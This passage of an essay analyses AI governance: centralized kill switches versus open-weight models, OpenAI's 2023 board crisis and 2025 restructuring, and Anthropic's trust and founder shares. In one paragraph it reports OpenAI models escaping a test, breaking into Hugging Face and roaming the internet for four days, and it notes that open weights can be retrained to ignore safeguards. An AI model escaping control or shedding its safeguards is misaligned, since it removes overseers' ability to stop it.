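The June order ended with a fix that would have been impossible for an open model. Anthropic trained a better classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones, and every user got it at once when Fable 5 came back. The company says the classifier stops the method Amazon found more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks more harmless requests.

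The publisher of an open model can release a corrected version, but it can't make anyone install it or recall the old one. Anyone with a copy can also run the model without a classifier, or retrain it to ignore its safeguards. If the order in the example with 100 organizations required them to add a safeguard instead of shutting down, the chance that all of them would obey would again be one in 38,000, and on average ten would not. The independence that keeps the model available would therefore keep unsafe copies available too, and someone who wants to misuse the model needs to find only one of them.

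Many copies therefore protect access to a model, but they don't give people joint control over its use. No holder can vote on what another does with its copy. A hospital that runs an open model doesn't have to worry that Anthropic or the Commerce Department will switch it off, but its patients depend on whoever manages the hospital's computers. If an intruder alters that copy, the unaltered copies at other hospitals don't protect these patients.

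Critics of decentralization think losing a central kill switch will matter more as AI systems begin to act on their own. After OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026) pointed out that they had moved around the internet unchecked for four days. Representative Ted Lieu had also signed the June letter asking Lutnick to justify the order against Anthropic. These positions are compatible, since someone can want a kill switch and also want limits on who may use it.

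Parties on both sides of the wider argument over the June dispute want such limits. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process based on technical facts. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards for doing so, and Rasser (2026) wants remedies short of a complete shutdown in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. One way to allow quick action and still have a check on it would be to let a single official suspend a model for a few days. The suspension would then lapse unless a court or a second agency had seen the evidence and agreed to extend it. This would divide control over suspensions while leaving the model in one place, where its developer could still repair it.

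Kryś and colleagues take no position on whether decentralizing AI development is good, but recommend judging it by its marginal risk, the danger it adds beyond what people can already do without it. The same test could help a developer decide whether to publish a model's weights. If Kimi K2.7 already had the abilities that Amazon's researchers had found in Fable 5, there was little reason to keep those abilities from the public. The case for publishing Mythos 5's weights would be much weaker. Anthropic says the model is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people, and nobody could withdraw the weights if defenders turned out to need more time.

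## OpenAI and Anthropic: dividing control through boards and trusts

A developer that keeps its model in one place can still divide control of the company. A board can have the power to dismiss the chief executive, and a nonprofit or a trust can choose the board. OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. He returned four days later, and most of the directors who had dismissed him lost their seats.

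### Four days in November

OpenAI was then a nonprofit that controlled a company whose outside investors had no vote on who ran it. The nonprofit's board had six members, including Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. On November 17, the other four dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. They said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, as Stokel-Walker recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026).

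Nobody seriously disputed that the board could do this. But Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, supplied its computers and had rights to use its technology. Microsoft had no seat on the board and heard about the dismissal only shortly before the public did. On November 20 it announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new research group. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the four directors behind the dismissal, also signed.

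OpenAI announced Altman's return late on November 21. Adam D'Angelo was the only one of the four directors to keep his seat, and Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers joined him on the board. Altman did not rejoin the board until March 2024.

### Capture or correction?

This can be seen as capture because the nonprofit was meant to keep financial interests from overriding OpenAI's mission, and people with financial interests overrode the nonprofit within a week. Many employees had been expecting to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the crisis might have ended the deal. Microsoft could exert pressure without a vote by offering jobs to the whole staff.

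Others see a correction by people with a legitimate stake. The directors gave the staff no specific example of what Altman had concealed, and they went through two interim chief executives in three days. The employees who signed the letter had built the company and would have had to live with the result. According to a summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, an outside law firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust between Altman and the old board and found that concerns about product safety had not prompted it. This weakens the view that financial pressure overrode a safety check. But the firm was working for the new board, and OpenAI never published the full report. Stokel-Walker notes that the events are still contested.

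For distributed control, how the dismissal was undone matters more than whether it was wise. If the directors had found proof of serious wrongdoing, the staff might have been less united, but Microsoft could have made the same offer. Formally, controlling the board took four of its six votes, but Altman's supporters prevailed by winning over one director and convincing the others that OpenAI would collapse if they stayed.

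Altman's reinstatement at OpenAI fits the definition of capture only in part, because no single party took control of the board despite the pressure on it. Microsoft got a non-voting observer seat, and Altman had to accept an investigation. Still, later directors know that three of the four who dismissed him lost their seats, which may make them hesitate to do the same.

### OpenAI since 2025

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%. The attorneys general of Delaware and California let the change go ahead on conditions. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, announced these on October 28:

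- The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On questions of safety and security, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission and must ignore shareholders' returns.
- The foundation's safety committee can stop the release of a model, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair can't be a director of the company, but can attend its board meetings and see what its directors see.
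- Within a year, the foundation needed at least two directors, including that chair, who did not also sit on the company's board.
- The attorney general gets advance notice of major changes in governance.

The safety committee's power to stop a release is probably easier to use than the power the board tried to use in 2023, when it removed a popular chief executive. Fewer employees would feel they had to choose a side over a single release. The fifth condition deals with a different weakness, which is that the foundation is mostly supervising itself if the same people sit on both boards. Two outsiders don't change that much unless their colleagues listen to them. The foundation also has a financial reason to hesitate, because most of its wealth is its stake in the company.

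The attorneys general are more independent. They don't need OpenAI's money, and OpenAI's employees don't work for them, so can't threaten them with resignation. But they rely on OpenAI to tell them about changes, and they can agree to relax the conditions. If OpenAI's structure makes it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price, an expert quoted by Fortune (2026) would not be surprised to see the company ask them to do so.

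### Anthropic's two special shares

Anthropic sold shares to the public first. They were due to start trading on November 19, 2026, at an offer price of $83 (Anthropic, 2026). Two shares that are not traded on the stock exchange carry most of the power.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a share that lets it elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors, currently four of seven, according to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26. The share carries no right to profits, and the trustees are not allowed to hold Anthropic stock directly.

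The other special share belongs to a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders. This share carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else that shareholders decide, including the election of the remaining three directors, and public shareholders divide the other 49.9%. Issuing more stock doesn't dilute it, and the founders keep it even if they give away nearly all their ordinary shares (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, 2026).

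This rules out the kind of purchase that emptied BonkDAO. Someone who spent about $81 billion to buy all 980 million shares in the offering could not elect a director against the founders' wishes. Anyone seeking control has to win over founders or trustees instead, and both groups are small.

A majority of the founders who remain in their company decides how to vote its share. That currently takes four people. If four founders left, two of the remaining three could cast 50.1% of the votes. The share disappears only after the company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. If the founders can't agree, the share's votes are divided in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes, so the public shareholders decide the outcome.

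*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the trust has five seats, one of which was vacant when Anthropic issued its final prospectus. Trustees serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit, and they choose new trustees by majority vote after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board. With four trustees in office, three can therefore decide who joins. A captured majority could keep choosing allies as trustees, who would then choose most of the board.

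#### The majority that lasted a month

The trust has had trouble keeping its majority on Anthropic's board. Vas Narasimhan's appointment in April 2026 first gave it that majority. In May, one of the four directors chosen by the trust resigned, and the seat was still empty on October 7, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by loops (2026) on the forum LessWrong. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, had the tie-breaking vote.

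For about five months, the trust lacked its majority because it had not filled a seat. Zinner's diagram of the new structure shows that filling one of the trust's four seats requires an additional approval. Whoever gives that approval could cause another three–three split by withholding it.

### Who can change the trust

The trust's power has no end date, but a large enough supermajority of stockholders can change it. The lawyers who helped design the trust wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that this could act as a check on the trustees. The required supermajority would grow as the technology became more powerful and the trustees gained experience.

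Loops found that the charter in force before the share sale had no such override. Under that charter, the trust's special share could become an ordinary one only if the trust agreed and several classes of shareholders approved by supermajority. Loops concluded that the power to overrule the trustees must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not then published. In June, Fortune had also described a supermajority of investors as able to end the arrangement.

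Under the October filing, employees other than the founders receive a special class of shares that have no financial value and carry votes only on certain limited matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. On that reading, outside investors can no longer overrule it alone, and neither can the founders.

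How much the employees' vote protects the trust depends on the majority it requires and on how independent employees are of the founders. The founders run the company, so an employee who votes against them may be voting against their own manager. In 2023, OpenAI's staff had no formal vote but still forced out most of the directors who had dismissed their chief executive. If the trust's directors dismissed Amodei, Anthropic's staff would have a legal way to take his side.

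That could also be a safeguard. Employees who understand the models might be the first to notice that someone had captured three trustees, and they could then help the founders remove those trustees. But the employees can't act without the founders, so the arrangement protects against a bad trust only if the founders are honest.

### Starting, blocking and depending

The table compares what each body's formal powers let it do and what it needs from others to use them. A sale of either company would normally require approval from its board and then its shareholders, so at Anthropic the trust's directors and the founders could each refuse a sale.

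| Body | What it can start | What it can block | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | Replacing the company's directors | The release of a model | The company's information, and the value of its own stake |
| Attorneys general | Legal action over the 2025 conditions | Changes that would break the conditions | Notice and information from OpenAI |
| Anthropic's trust | Replacing four of seven directors | Company decisions, if its directors agree | The company's information, and the founders and employees leaving its powers alone |
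| Founders' company | Electing three directors | Any general shareholder resolution | Agreement among most of the remaining founders |
| Anthropic's employees | Nothing by their votes alone | Changes to specified protections | Their salaries and the value of their ordinary shares |
| Anthropic's suppliers | Nothing by vote | Some further funding, if Anthropic misses its targets | Anthropic's payments |

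Accounts differ on whether the trust can halt company decisions. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) says it can. But Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) points out that the filing denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. They can advise the company, and they can choose directors who might vote to stop a decision, such as a model release. If those directors refuse, the trustees have to replace them, and by then the company may already have released the model.

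#### Information

The trustees also need to know about a problem before they can stop it. The charter that loops examined required Anthropic to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. This requirement is useful, but a model can become dangerous without being transferred.

The four trustees are the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, the physicist Christopher Stubbs, and Neil Shah and Richard Fontaine, who each run another organization. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That may be fine for judging a merger, but the trustees would need technical advice to judge a model. If that advice comes from the executives they supervise, they are in much the same position as Bybit's signers, who all trusted one screen. Requiring two employees to approve access to the weights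 doesn't solve this problem, because the company's managers choose those employees.

#### Money

Anthropic's largest suppliers have no general voting rights, but some can set conditions on its funding through contracts. After the share sale, Amazon owned 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, both through non-voting shares, according to Zinner. Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, according to Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026). The chipmaker AMD releases money as Anthropic receives and deploys AMD's chips. Broadcom supplies equipment and offers to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion for the rent. At 9% interest, the full loan would add about $3.8 billion to the debt in the first year.

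A board that withdrew a popular model would reduce revenue, which could in turn reduce the funding available from Google, while the company would still have bills to pay. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, counted $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure, and Zinner puts all commitments at about $900 billion. Zinner points out that the existence of these contractual rights doesn't show that a supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. A supplier may not need to, since the directors can see what rights the contracts give it.

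For now, though, Anthropic can afford to say no. It kept about $117 billion from the share sale, and $70.7 billion of its commitments fall due in the year after September 30. At that rate, the new money would cover about 20 months of commitments without any revenue, though not salaries or other costs. The sale also turned $12.5 billion of conditional funding from Google and AMD into cash. Selling shares to the public may have made a short pause easier to afford, even if it created more people who would object to one.

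### When a veto costs too much

A veto holder has to consider what happens after the veto. Suppose a board thinks that dismissing its chief executive would prevent harm worth 60, in whatever units it uses, and would cause disruption worth 10. If the staff stay, the board gains 50. If the staff leave for a competitor, the cost rises to 90, and the board prevents nothing because the same people do the same work elsewhere. With q as the probability that they leave, the expected gain is

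50 × (1 − q) − 90 × q = 50 − 140q

which is positive only if q is below about 36%. The board's legal power is the same at every value of q. Someone who wants to defeat the veto can leave the charter alone and make a believable threat to leave. Microsoft's offer and the employees' letter did this in 2023, by raising the cost of the dismissal and making it look pointless.

Competition can discourage a veto even without any threat. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic says in its filing that it will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve itself, and that it won't slow down on its own. A director who believes both statements will expect Anthropic to lose its position after a veto, and a competitor to build the system anyway. That expectation discourages a veto whether or not it is correct.

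The law can make it easier for directors to put other concerns ahead of shareholders' returns. In an Associated Press report published by ABC News as *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, said that Elon Musk's offer for Twitter was so high that its directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing it, even if they distrusted Musk. Directors of a public benefit corporation can weigh such a concern, which protects them from one kind of lawsuit. But the company still has to pay its suppliers, and its engineers can still resign. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test will come if public benefit becomes costly.

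The developers who canceled hostile proposals at Yam and Venus had almost nothing to lose by blocking a theft, and their users were grateful. A board that blocks a profitable model has to disappoint customers, investors and the company's staff, possibly over a danger that most of them don't believe in. The good record of vetoes in DAOs is therefore weak evidence that a veto over an AI company would work.

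A veto is easier to use if it is narrow and its holder has prepared for it. A committee could have the power to pause one release for a month, and publish beforehand which test results would lead it to do so. Staff would then know the reason for a pause on the first day, unlike OpenAI's employees in 2023. The committee would also need its own technical advisers and a budget that the company can't cut.

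Another option is to give the veto to someone who wouldn't be hurt by using it. The Commerce Department's order took Fable 5 offline within hours, and Anthropic's employees couldn't pressure the department by threatening to join a competitor. For the same reason, little would have discouraged the department from using its power badly. OpenAI's directors gave up within days in 2023 because they faced so much resistance. When an official faces no such resistance, a court or a second agency needs to provide it.
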